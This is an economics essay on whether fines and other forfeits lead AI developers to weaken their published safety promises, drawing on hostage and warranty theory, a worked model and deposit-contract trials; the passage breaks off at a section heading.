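# Whether penalties for broken promises lead AI developers to promise less

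## Forfeits, promises and AI safety frameworks

A forfeit is what someone loses by breaking a promise, such as a deposit, a fine or their reputation. For example, a dieter might give a friend $100 to keep if the dieter doesn't lose weight, or a builder might accept a deduction from the price for each week a house is late. A promise with a stated forfeit is a forfeit-backed commitment. People tend to believe it more readily than a bare promise because the promiser has something to lose.

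Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to test them for dangerous abilities, to safeguard the models that have such abilities, and in some cases to stop work until the safeguards are good enough. For most of that time, a company that broke a promise risked little beyond embarrassment. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California can now fine a large developer that breaches its own published safety framework. The threat of a fine gives a developer a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to promise less, to word its promises more loosely, or to put them in documents the fine doesn't cover.

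### Why a hostage makes a promise believable

The standard account of how forfeits support promises comes from Oliver Williamson, an American economist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize for his work on how firms govern their contracts. He published it as an article in 1983 and in a fuller version in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Williamson looked at what two parties could arrange between themselves, because he thought courts often didn't enforce promises as knowledgeably and cheaply as most lawyers and economists of the time assumed. Rulers once exchanged hostages to secure their agreements, and he claimed that businesses do the economic equivalent all the time.

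In his model, a buyer orders goods from a supplier and, once demand is known, either takes them or cancels. To make the goods cheaply, the supplier has to buy equipment that has no other use. If the buyer cancels, the supplier bears that cost alone, so a supplier who anticipates this charges for the risk.

For example, suppose the goods are equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the buyer, and the supplier spends $10 on equipment and a further $30 on production. With no pledge, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even, so the buyer confirms the order only when the goods are worth more than $50, which is half the time. If the buyer pledges $10, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels, the supplier can break even at $40. The buyer then confirms whenever the goods are worth more than $30, which is 70% of the time. These are the cases in which the goods are worth making,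 because their value exceeds the $30 production cost. The buyer's average gain rises from $12.50 to $14.50.

If the buyer's valuation is spread evenly between 0 and 1, equipment costs *k* and production costs *v*, the price without a pledge solves *p = v + k/(1 − p)*. With a pledge of *k*, which the supplier values in full, the price falls to *v + k*, and the buyer confirms whenever the goods are worth more than *v*.

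The buyer posts the pledge willingly because the supplier charges him a lower price in return. But in this model he can make only one promise, to take one unit or pay. He cannot offer to take half a unit, or to take the goods "where appropriate". The pledge raises the promise's credibility (how likely an informed observer thinks it is that the promiser will keep it) but cannot change its ambition (how much the promise would require if kept). Outside the model, promisers choose what to promise, and a heavier forfeit may change what they choose.

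Williamson also saw three problems with cash bonds. The party holding the bond may provoke a breach or find a technicality to keep the money. The buyer may be unable to check that the supplier bought the equipment the bond is meant to cover. And all complex contracts leave gaps, over which the parties then haggle. He also distinguished two functions of a hostage, such as a bond. It screens, since people who expect to break a promise are less willing to offer one, and it binds, since the promiser has something to lose afterwards. For screening alone, the hostage can be worthless to whoever holds it. In Williamson's example, a king who cherishes two daughters equally should offer the ugly one, because his own loss is the same and the other side has less reason to contrive a breach. A safety bond payable to a developer's rival or auditor would likewise give the recipient a reason to contrive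 a breach.

### Posted money, fines and reputation

Posted money is the form of forfeit closest to Williamson's hostage. The promiser hands over the money in advance, usually in an amount it has agreed to, and has to show that it kept its promise to get the money back. Someone has to hold the money, and someone has to judge whether the promise was kept.

With a fine, unlike a forfeit, the burden is on the authority, and the promiser keeps its money until the authority has noticed the breach, proved it and won any appeal. If an authority manages to impose a $1 million fine for one breach in five, each breach costs the firm $200,000 on average, and anything that makes a breach harder to prove, including loose wording, lowers that average. A legislature usually sets the amount of the fine, leaving the firm to choose only the promise.

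Nobody sets the size of a reputational loss. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) distinguishes supports for exchange that people agree on deliberately, such as hostages, audits and disclosure, from those that sometimes arise spontaneously, such as the trust a trader earns through a history of good experience. A company's reputation suffers only if outsiders notice and agree that it broke a promise, and the company decides for itself how much their disapproval matters compared with a lead over a competitor.

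A forfeit for breaking a promise, whatever its kind, does not affect anyone who declines to make one. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) includes this in a model of an AI race, where two players can agree beforehand to play safe in every round. The deal stands only if both accept. The other player or an outside institution such as the European Union may punish a player who agrees and then cuts corners, but not one who refuses and cuts corners, which the paper calls "honest" unsafe behaviour. The threat of punishment can therefore deter players from signing as well as from cheating. If either refuses, both race unsafely, even if the other was willing to play safe.

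### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve of these twenty companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

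Most of these documents rest on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have given safeguards in place, or to delay, if a model reaches a stated capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of models that could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for it, but users may find ways around the refusals, and anyone who obtains the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may be able to train the refusals out. A serious commitment therefore has to cover both the model's behaviour and the security of its weights.

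A conditional promise requires little of a developer until a model nears the threshold, so a developer can make a demanding promise while its models are weak and learn only later what keeping it would require. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine. All twelve developers also described how they would update their documents, so a developer can rewrite a promise before it has to keep it.

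How much these promises bind depends on their wording. Meta wrote that if it assesses a model as having reached its critical risk threshold, and cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". An outsider can tell that Meta would breach this promise by continuing development after making that assessment and finding no mitigation. xAI introduced its framework as an outline of the thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage safety. No act could breach that sentence, because it also allows xAI not to use them.

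The contrast is less clear than the two verbs suggest. Meta makes the assessment itself, and "cannot be mitigated" leaves it some room. xAI used a weaker verb but relied on numerical benchmarks more heavily than most of the other developers. OpenAI combined a firm verb with a flexible standard. It does not deploy models above its "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. To tell whether a promise has become vaguer, a reader has to check the verb, the standard, and who decides whether the developer has met it.

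### Safety bonds and the White House Accord

As of October 2026, no AI developer appears to have posted money that it would lose by breaking a safety promise, and nobody appears to have published a proposal for exactly that. The closest ideas tie the loss of money to harm rather than to a broken promise.

One of them, in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), adapts the catastrophe bond, which insurers use to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. Investors would pay into a separate legal entity. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. Until then, the developer would pay them a yearly coupon, which the article estimates at 10–14% of the sum invested. Five large developers paying about $10 million a year each would support $350–500 million of cover. The coupon would give developers an incentive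 for safety because it would rise or fall with an independent index of each developer's audited practices. But the money at stake would be the investors', so a developer that quietly abandoned a promise would face only a somewhat higher coupon, and only if the index picked up the change.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a mathematical model of how affected people might authorise AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf), comes closer to Williamson's hostage. A company deploying an agent posts a bond, which it loses if an authorised run causes verified harm. In return, its liability is capped at the size of the bond, but only while the agent stays within its authorised limits. The bond makes the company bear the cost of expected harm and signals what sort of company it is, which correspond to Williamson's binding and screening. A forfeited bond is destroyed rather than paid to a holder,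 but people with attested harm receive compensation, so people may still have a motive to contrive claims.

Both schemes respond to harm, but a company can break a safety promise without causing any, for example if it skips a test and nothing goes wrong. It is also unclear who would reward a developer for posting a bond against the promise itself. Williamson's buyer got a lower price from a particular supplier, but the public has no price to lower. The evidence about AI developers therefore concerns fines and reputation, and evidence about bonds has to come from other fields.

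In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, with no penalty for ignoring them, so only the companies' reputations were at stake. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These figures probably understate what the companies did, because a firm that secures its weights without disclosing it also scores zero. To score the companies, the researchers had to turn the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, because the original wording gave no way to decide whether a company had complied.

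The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on the same force. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. The one-page text describes four layers of checking: internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* makes clear that the accord is legally unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The signatories named no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so nobody has the job of establishing whether a company has broken its promises.

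In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of national-security agreements with companies criticized the pact's verbs. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and the writer found "will" only where they undertake to meet regularly. The writer argued that government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever show statements worded that way to be false. This is slightly harsh, since the passages reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) include a statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". But the commitment is to "robust" controls, and each company will judge for itself what counts as robust.

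### Promising less and delivering less

A weaker promise need not mean less safety. As a crude measure, delivered safety is the level promised multiplied by the chance that the developer keeps the promise, with a broken promise counting as zero. A developer that promises level 10 and keeps the promise half the time delivers 5. If the threat of a fine leads it to promise 6 and keep the promise nine times in ten, delivered safety rises to 5.4. If it instead promises 4 and always keeps the promise, delivered safety falls to 4. The measure gives no credit to a company that promised ten tests and ran eight, and it leaves out precautions that a company takes without promising them, but it does distinguish how much a developer promises from how much safety it delivers.

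Forfeits might lead AI developers to promise less, to deliver less, or to hide the change in vaguer wording. These are separate questions, and the evidence may well support a different answer to each. Published documents are evidence of what developers promise. Evidence of what they deliver has to come from their conduct, such as the tests they ran, the releases they held back and the incidents they had.

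Vague wording, which leaves open whether a given act is a breach, makes both harder to measure. If a developer replaced "we will stop development" with "we may pause where appropriate", its policy would still have a passage about halting, and a reader who only checked which topics it covered could count the promise as unchanged. The developer might also go on pausing as it did before, and the only change would be that it no longer risked a fine for failing to.

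## How the size of a forfeit changes what a firm promises

A larger forfeit can lead a firm to promise either more or less, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a firm promises a level of safety between 0 and 10, such as the number of safeguards it will have working before it releases a model. Each level costs the firm *c* to deliver. The firm learns *c* only after making the promise, and *c* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the firm breaks the promise, it delivers nothing and loses the forfeit, *F*.

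Once the firm knows its costs, it keeps the promise if doing so costs no more than the forfeit. For example, if the firm promised 10 and the forfeit is 8, it keeps the promise when *c* is 0.8 or less, which is 40% of the time.

The firm makes promises to earn credit, meaning benefits such as customers, recruits or goodwill from governments. Suppose a promise of *s* earns credit of 4√*s* if people believe it fully. A promise of 1 then earns 4, a promise of 4 earns 8 and a promise of 9 earns 12, so each extra level adds less than the one before. Credit, costs and forfeits are all in the same units, say millions of dollars. The firm picks the promise that leaves it with the most credit after its expected costs.

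### When the audience takes promises at face value

If people give full credit for a promise without asking whether the firm will keep it, a firm that faces no forfeit promises 10, receives credit of 12.6 and delivers nothing.

With a forfeit, the firm has two sensible strategies. The first is to promise only what it will always deliver. Keeping a promise of *s* costs *s* on average, because the average value of *c* is 1, and 4√*s* − *s* is largest when *s* is 4. The firm then earns 8, spends 4 on average and gains 4 on average. It can use this strategy once the forfeit reaches 8, because a promise of 4 can cost as much as 8 to keep.

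Alternatively, the firm can promise 10 and keep the promise only when that costs less than the forfeit, *F*. This happens with probability *F*/20. The cost then averages *F*/2, so keeping the promise saves an average of *F*/2 compared with paying the forfeit. The firm's expected loss is therefore *F* − (*F*/20)(*F*/2), or *F* − *F*²/40. With a forfeit of 12, the loss is 8.4 and the firm gains 12.6 − 8.4 = 4.2, slightly more than the 4 it would gain from the modest promise. With a forfeit of 13, the loss is 8.8 and the gain is 3.9, so the firm switches to promising 4.

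| Forfeit | Firm promises | Firm keeps the promise | Delivered safety | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 20% | 2 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4.2 |
| 13 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 4.0 |

The firm never picks a promise between these two strategies. The largest promise it would always keep is *F*/2. For any promise *s* above that, its expected loss is *F* − *F*²/(4*s*), which never exceeds the forfeit. A firm that already expects to break its promise most of the time can therefore promise more with little increase in its expected loss, while its credit keeps growing. If overpromising benefits the firm at all, it does best to promise the maximum.

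The switch happens at a forfeit of exactly 4√10, or about 12.65. At that point delivered safety falls from 6.3 to 4, but the rate at which the firm keeps its word rises from 63% to 100%, so that rate alone would make the change look like an improvement. The firm's promises stay the same for any forfeit up to 12.65 and then drop sharply. If real firms behave like this, we can't infer much about the effect of a large fine from the fact that a small one left promises unchanged.

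### When the audience discounts promises

Suppose people use the firm's range of costs and the size of the forfeit to work out how likely the firm is to keep its promise, and multiply the credit by that probability. If the forfeit is 4, a promise of 10 now earns only 20% of 12.6, or 2.5, and costs the firm 3.6 on average. A promise of 2 earns 5.7 and costs 2 on average, leaving a gain of 3.7.

The same holds for other forfeits. Raising the promise above *F*/2 lowers the firm's credit, because people's doubts grow faster than the promise, and it also raises the expected loss. So the firm promises *F*/2, up to a maximum of 4, and always keeps its promise. With no forfeit, nothing the firm says earns any credit. With a forfeit of 4 it promises 2, and with a forfeit of 8 it promises 4, so here a larger forfeit raises the promise.

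Raising the forfeit above 8 doesn't change what the firm promises. A larger forfeit makes the promise more believable but doesn't make safety any cheaper, and at these costs the firm doesn't want to promise more than 4. It would promise more only if safeguards were cheaper or the reward for ambition were larger.

Whether the firm wants a forfeit also depends on its audience. With sceptics, it gains nothing without a forfeit and 4 with a forfeit of 8, so it would volunteer for one, as Williamson's buyer does. With believers, every increase in the forfeit leaves it worse off, so it would lobby against forfeits. A developer's reaction to a proposed fine is therefore some evidence of how much it thinks people already believe its promises, though it may also just dislike paying fines.

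Real audiences probably include some people who take promises at face value and others who discount them. Suppose each group provides half the credit. At a forfeit of about 4.5, the firm then cuts its promise from 10 to about 2.3. Delivered safety doesn't fall, because a firm that promises 10 and keeps the promise 22.5% of the time also delivers about 2.3 on average. Larger forfeits raise the promise and the delivered safety until both reach 4. In this model, a larger forfeit reduces delivered safety only if more than about 70% of the credit comes from people who take promises at face value.

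So the effect of a larger forfeit depends on how sceptical the audience is, and a firm can promise much less while delivering just as much. The 70% figure depends on the numbers I chose for costs and credit, but it seems likely to hold more widely that a forfeit reduces promises more when people readily believe promises that carry little penalty.

### Warranties and what a low promise reveals

So far we have assumed that the sceptical audience knows the firm's costs. Usually it doesn't, and then people may be able to infer from the promise what kind of firm they are dealing with. Economists worked this out for warranties, which are promises with a forfeit, since the seller pays if the product breaks.

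A warranty costs a seller more if its products often break. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a 1977 model by Michael Spence in which many sellers compete and the better firms offer larger warranties. Buyers who know how warranties and quality are related can infer a product's quality from its warranty, so a small warranty suggests lower quality.

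*No Pain, No Gain* (Kirmani and Rao, 2000), a review of how firms signal quality, explains when a signal works by comparing payoffs. Buyers can tell careful firms from careless ones if careful firms do better by signalling and careless firms do better by not signalling. If both do better by signalling, buyers learn nothing from the signal.

Suppose the example has a second, more careful firm whose cost per level is never more than 1. With a forfeit of 13, the careful firm promises 10, always keeps the promise and gains 7.6, compared with 6 if it promised 4. The first, careless firm gains 4 by promising 4 and would gain 3.9 by promising 10, even if everyone mistook it for the careful firm. So the two firms make different promises, and people can safely believe the one that promises 10. With a forfeit of 12, the careless firm would gain 4.2 by copying the promise of 10, so people could no longer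 identify the careful firm by that promise.

The careless firm drops its promise at the same forfeit as before, again because people believe its promise if they mistake it for a careful firm. With one firm, that drop looked like a loss, but it also gives people reason to believe the careful firm's promise. If a fine leads some AI developers to cut their promises and others to stand by theirs, readers may learn more from the difference than they did from the earlier promises, which were all ambitious.

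Grossman's own argument holds even without competing sellers. He imagines a seller of boxes that could each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but can be vague. If the seller promises "at least six apples", buyers should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. They should likewise assume that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Sellers know buyers will reason this way, so they all disclose the exact number.

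Grossman gets a similar result when buyers can't check quality but can see whether the product breaks. A full warranty leaves the buyer equally well off whether or not the product breaks, so the buyer doesn't need to know its quality. A good seller would always do better with a full warranty at a high price than with any partial warranty that buyers might wrongly accept. Buyers therefore treat a partial warranty as a sign that something is wrong, and in equilibrium even bad sellers offer a full one. In Spence's model, by contrast, bad sellers make small promises and so reveal themselves.

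An audience that reasoned like Grossman's buyers would read "appropriate safeguards" as the weakest safeguards that anyone could call appropriate, so a developer would gain nothing by being vague. But AI promises may not meet the conditions for this argument. Outsiders must be able to check the statement. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because it isn't clear what "best" means. The seller must also know the truth, and buyers must know that the seller knows it. A developer may be vague about its safeguards for a model two years away because it doesn't yet know what they will cost, and readers can't tell whether it is hiding something.

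Warranties also depend on enforcement. Wehrt (1998), in the encyclopedia chapter *Warranties*, points out that careless sellers could imitate the promise for free if courts didn't hold them to it. Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, considered the case where some buyers never seek redress. Unclaimed warranties reduce the seller's expected loss, much as patchy enforcement reduces the expected fine.

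Wehrt also reports a result from Spence that resembles the case of the believing audience. If buyers who are indifferent to risk underestimate how often products fail, sellers in a competitive market offer no warranty. Suppose a careless firm makes a product for $50 that breaks 30% of the time, and a careful firm makes one for $60 that breaks 10% of the time. A breakage costs the buyer $100. Including breakages, the careless product costs $80 on average and the careful one $70. But if buyers think that products break only a third as often as they do, they estimate these costs at $60 and about $63. They buy the careless product without a warranty, and the careful firm can't win them over by offering one, because a full warranty would raise its price to $70. Wehrt's own example has the same structure, and he concludes that buyers end up with the wrong firms as well as the wrong contracts.

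He considers three remedies: compulsory warranties, compulsory disclosure of failure rates, and letting the careful firm advertise how its rival's products compare. He expects comparative advertising to be cheapest, because the careful firm has a motive to inform buyers. Strict liability instead makes firms pay for harm regardless of what they promised, so a firm can't reduce its liability by promising less. According to *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, strict liability gives firms the right incentive to prevent accidents even if consumers underestimate their losses, though firms with market power then sell too little.

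A limited promise is not always a sign of a bad product. Warranties often exclude commercial use or careless maintenance because, according to Wehrt, buyers influence whether the product fails. Manufacturers tend to give longer cover to sealed internal parts, which buyers can't reach. An AI developer may likewise promise more about the security of its own servers than about what people do with a model after release.

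The evidence on real warranties is mixed. *Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties* (Lázár, 2014) reviews attempts to estimate why American firms offer them. Choi and Ishii found that car buyers treated a long engine and transmission warranty as a sign of quality, and that this mattered more than buyers' dislike of risk. Chu and Chintagunta studied cars and computer servers and found evidence that warranties insure buyers, but none that they signal quality. An article in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that customers rate appliances with longer warranties as more reliable, but car makers with longer warranties get lower quality ratings.

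Reputation may be part of the explanation. In Choi and Ishii's comparisons, the newer brand offered two more years of warranty cover than the established one, with Hyundai offering more than Honda and Lexus more than BMW. A firm with a weak reputation may need a larger forfeit to earn the same trust, so the size of a forfeit can reflect low prior trust in the firm as well as the quality of its products.

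### When breaking a promise is reasonable

In the model, a broken promise counts as zero, but sometimes the firm is right to break one. Suppose each level of safety is worth 1.2 to the public, so a promise of 10 is worth 12. If keeping that promise turns out to cost 18, the firm and the public together are better off if the firm breaks it. A forfeit of 12 leads the firm to make the right choice, because it keeps the promise only when the cost is 12 or less. A firm that had already promised 10 and faced a forfeit of 30 would deliver it even at a cost of 20.

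For severe risks, the benefit of keeping a promise may be far larger than 12, which would weaken the case for letting firms pay to break it. But nobody knows exactly which safeguards will be worth having in three years. A promise that can't be revised as new information arrives can commit a developer to tests that are no longer useful.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, analysed this problem by asking which choices someone saving for retirement should rule out in advance. The saver may need some of the money early, for example because of illness, and only the saver will know how urgent the need is. The saver will also be tempted to spend too much whether or not there is a need.

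If no new information is coming, the saver should fix a plan now. If there is no temptation, the saver should keep every option open. If both matter, Amador and colleagues found that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings, which applies however urgent the saver later claims the need to be. Temptation leads people who want to spend the most to spend more than they would earlier have wanted to even in the most urgent case, so extra room would only let them give in to it.

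The simplest arrangement lets the saver choose freely above the minimum. Whether this is the best arrangement depends on how the possible needs are distributed, but if temptation is mild, it is best for nearly any distribution. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be.

The same reasoning applies to a disagreement between two parties if one of them has private information and a known bias. Amador and colleagues apply it to a government that wants to spend more than its citizens would like. There, the minimum on saving becomes a cap on spending. Halac and Yared extend the analysis to governments whose circumstances change slowly, on the grounds that no fiscal constitution can cover every contingency.

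The relationship between a developer and the public looks similar. The developer knows more about what a safeguard would cost and whether it is still useful, but it also wants to release its models sooner than the public might like. The argument would then favour a few requirements that hold in all circumstances, with the developer free to decide what to do beyond them. A forfeit attached to whatever the developer chooses to promise sets no such minimum, since the developer can respond by promising less.

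Amador and colleagues point out that the trade-off disappears if outsiders can observe and verify the new information, because the parties can then write it into the agreement. If-then commitments are an attempt to do this, but they work only to the extent that an outsider can check how the developer measured the model's capabilities. If the developer alone decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, it again has private information and a bias.

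The saver could also allow early spending but agree to destroy some of the money whenever spending exceeds a set amount. Economists call this money burning, and it works much like a forfeit. Amador and colleagues concluded that it was unnecessary when there were only two possible levels of need. Ambrus and Egorov corrected this in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showing that money burning can be part of the best arrangement in that case, and that people with the greatest need may have to burn money even when needs vary continuously. So a forfeit that firms sometimes pay isn't necessarily badly designed.

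### Why some terms are better left open

There can also be a good reason for a vague promise. Contracts often leave obligations unspecified, including ones that the parties could easily have written down. In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argued that if a court can't verify some of what the parties do, it is often best to leave other things unspecified as well, even things a court could verify. The more usual explanations are that writing contracts takes effort and that nobody can foresee everything.

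A contract that rewards only the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest. Suppose a developer promises to run ten named tests and also to search hard for dangers that nobody has thought of. An authority can check whether the developer ran the tests, but not how hard it searched. If the authority fines the developer only for skipping tests, the developer may move its best people from the search to the tests.

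Another reason is that an open term lets one party respond to conduct it can see but not prove. For example, a regulator that hasn't agreed to a fixed approval date can take longer to approve a developer that seems to be searching half-heartedly. If the agreement set the date, the regulator would lose its only means of pressure.

This seems to conflict with Grossman's advice to assume the worst about a vague statement, but the effect of an open term depends on who interprets it. When the regulator does, the developer has a reason to behave well in ways that no contract could list. A term that the developer interprets itself, such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized", gives it no such reason, and Grossman's buyers would be right to assume the weakest reading.

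### What the model omits

The firm in the example chooses how much to promise but not how clearly to promise it. Suppose it could word a promise of 10 so loosely that an authority could prove only half the breaches. A forfeit of 13 would then become an expected forfeit of 6.5. If people still gave the vague promise full credit, the firm would gain 7.2 from it, compared with 4 from a clear promise of 4, so it would choose the vague one. Delivered safety would fall from 4 to 3.25, even though the published promise would be 10.

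The model counts only promised safety, so it may also overstate how much safety drops at the switch. A firm that cut its promise from 10 safeguards to 4 might still build all 10 if they turned out to be cheap.

The example leaves out competition, which would raise the cost of keeping a promise because a developer that delays a release may lose customers to one that doesn't. If competition doubled the firm's costs, the most it would want to promise a sceptical audience would fall from 4 to 1, and no forfeit, however large, would raise it. Over the range of numbers used here, once the forfeit is large enough to make the promise believable, the firm's costs matter more than the size of the forfeit.

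The example's most important omission may be that the firm can't rewrite its promise, whereas AI developers can revise their frameworks. If the firm could lower its promise without penalty after learning its costs, it would promise 10, collect the credit, and reduce the promise to nothing before it had to keep it. It would never breach its promise, and it would deliver no safety, whatever the size of the forfeit. A notice period, or a loss of credit whenever a developer weakens its promise, would restore some of the forfeit's effect, but only if the developer can't make the change before it has to start acting on the old promise.

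## What people stake and aim for in deposit contracts

Economists have studied real people making similar choices in deposit contracts, where someone puts up money and loses it if they miss a goal, such as giving up smoking or saving for school fees. Researchers can offer the contract to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who got no offer, which nobody can do with AI developers. This lets them measure how the contract changes behaviour as well as what people promise.

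### Whether to sign

Most people offered a deposit contract don't sign it. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a contract that staff of Green Bank, in the southern Philippines, offered to smokers in the street. A smoker opened an account with at least 50 pesos (about $1), could add money each week, and couldn't take any out for six months. The smoker then took a urine test for nicotine. Anyone who passed got the money back without interest, and the bank gave everyone else's money to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed.

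Of the smokers who signed, 74% had said beforehand that they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. The bank's staff noticed the smell of cigarettes on 28% of signers and 46% of the others. This looks like the screening that Williamson described.

The most informative test came a year after the offer, when the bank had already returned the deposits or given them away. Nobody had a financial reason to cheat, and smokers had only a day or two's notice. Those who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a comparison group, of whom 9% to 15% passed. The ranges depend on how the researchers counted people who refused the test or whom they couldn't find.

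That gain is an average over everyone who was offered the contract, including the 89% who declined it. If the offer had no effect on the people who declined, it must have raised the signers' chance of quitting by about 31 percentage points on the lowest estimate. Giné and colleagues warn against reading too much into that number. Hearing about the contract may have led some decliners to try to quit, and a contract that works for the 11% who wanted it might do little for everyone else. Of the 83 signers, 54 still failed the six-month test.

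In a larger American trial, *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, Halpern, French and colleagues divided 2,538 smokers between usual care, two reward programmes and two deposit programmes. The smokers were employees of CVS Caremark, a pharmacy company, and their relatives and friends. The rewards came to about $800 for staying off cigarettes for six months. In the deposit programme for individuals, as NEJM Journal Watch described it, a smoker paid $150 at the start and got it back as part of an $800 payment on success. These smokers could gain $650 and risked only $150, but the deposit still put most of them off. Across the programmes, 90% of smokers offered rewards accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered deposits.

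Of the smokers offered rewards, 15.7% stayed off cigarettes for six months, compared with 10.2% of those offered deposit contracts and 6.0% of those under usual care. But among the one in seven smokers who would accept either kind of programme, Halpern and colleagues estimated that the success rate was 13.2 percentage points higher with deposits than with rewards, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 22.8).

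A gain of 13.2 points for 13.7% of smokers comes to less than 2 points across everyone, too little to make up for the six in seven who didn't sign up. Someone who looked only at the people who signed would have picked the programme that helped fewer people. The same mistake would be easy to make with companies. If a few developers volunteered to post bonds behind their safety promises, they would probably have good records, but those records would be little evidence of what bonds could do for the developers that stayed out.

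The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom The Pharmaceutical Journal quoted on the American trial, wondered whether a smaller deposit might raise participation without making the programme less effective. The Philippine trial is some evidence against this, because smokers there could sign with $1 and nine in ten still declined. But they were poorer than the American participants, and the bank offered them no reward on top of their own money.

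### How much to stake

When people choose the size of their own forfeit, most choose the smallest one available. The best evidence comes from *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018), another Philippine experiment, run with a small rural bank. John's team went door to door in low- and middle-income areas and surveyed 913 people who had a large expense coming up, usually mothers who managed the household budget. About a week later, a marketer visited and helped each person write a savings plan with a goal, a date and regular instalments. The typical plan was to save 2,400 pesos, a little more than a week's household income, at about 150 pesos a week. Everyone also got an ordinary savings account with 100 pesos in it.

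The marketer then offered a randomly chosen half of the sample the option of making the plan binding. A client who fell three instalments behind would forfeit a penalty to charity. She could choose any penalty of at least 150 pesos, or at least 250 pesos if her goal was above 2,500. A quarter of the sample received an offer of an account that locked up their savings until they reached their goal or their date, but did not require further deposits. The last quarter received no further offer.

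Of the 423 people who heard about the binding plan, 114 (27%) took it up. By their goal dates, about 130 days later on average, people in the comparison group had added an average of 27 pesos to their accounts. The group offered the binding plan had saved 429 pesos more, even after subtracting the penalties and counting everyone who had declined. The locked accounts raised savings by 148 pesos, although more people wanted them (42%). The difference fits Amador and colleagues' argument for a minimum level of saving.

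Although the average gain was large, 63 of the 114 clients (55%) defaulted, while the other 51 made every payment. Of those who defaulted, 35 never made another deposit after opening the account, and 31 lost everything they had put in. Their penalties were between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. Of all clients, 80% had chosen the lowest penalty the bank allowed.

### Why a penalty can be too small to work

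John's explanation starts from present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose a woman plans to save 500 pesos this week, which would bring her benefits worth 600 pesos next week. When the time comes to save, she counts those benefits at half their value, 300 pesos, so she spends the money. A penalty of 200 pesos would be just enough to change her mind, because spending the 500 would then cost her 300 in lost benefits and 200 in penalty.

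Now suppose she knows she is impatient, but thinks she will count next week's benefits at 70% of their value. She expects the 600 to feel like 420, so she chooses a penalty of 80. When the moment comes, the 600 feels like only 300. Breaking the plan costs her that 300 plus the 80 penalty, which is less than the 500 she would have to put aside, so she breaks it and ends up 80 worse off than without the contract. She doesn't choose a larger penalty to be safe because it looks like a needless risk, since she would lose the money if an emergency stopped her from saving.

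The same risk can deter people who know themselves well. Suppose that each week there is a one-in-three chance of an emergency that wipes out the woman's income. In John's model, she then needs a penalty of about 217 pesos. She would lose it a third of the time, or about 72 pesos on average, while the plan is worth only about 44 pesos to her on average, so if she knows this she won't sign. If she overrates her patience, she thinks a penalty of 103 pesos will be enough, expects to lose 34 on average, and signs. People with a milder bias who are aware of it do sign, and they benefit.

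In this model, a penalty slightly below the necessary size does no good, and the client loses the money. Raising the minimum penalty helps only if the new minimum is high enough to work or to deter people from signing contracts they would break. Otherwise, the same people fail and lose more money.

### How well the savings data fit

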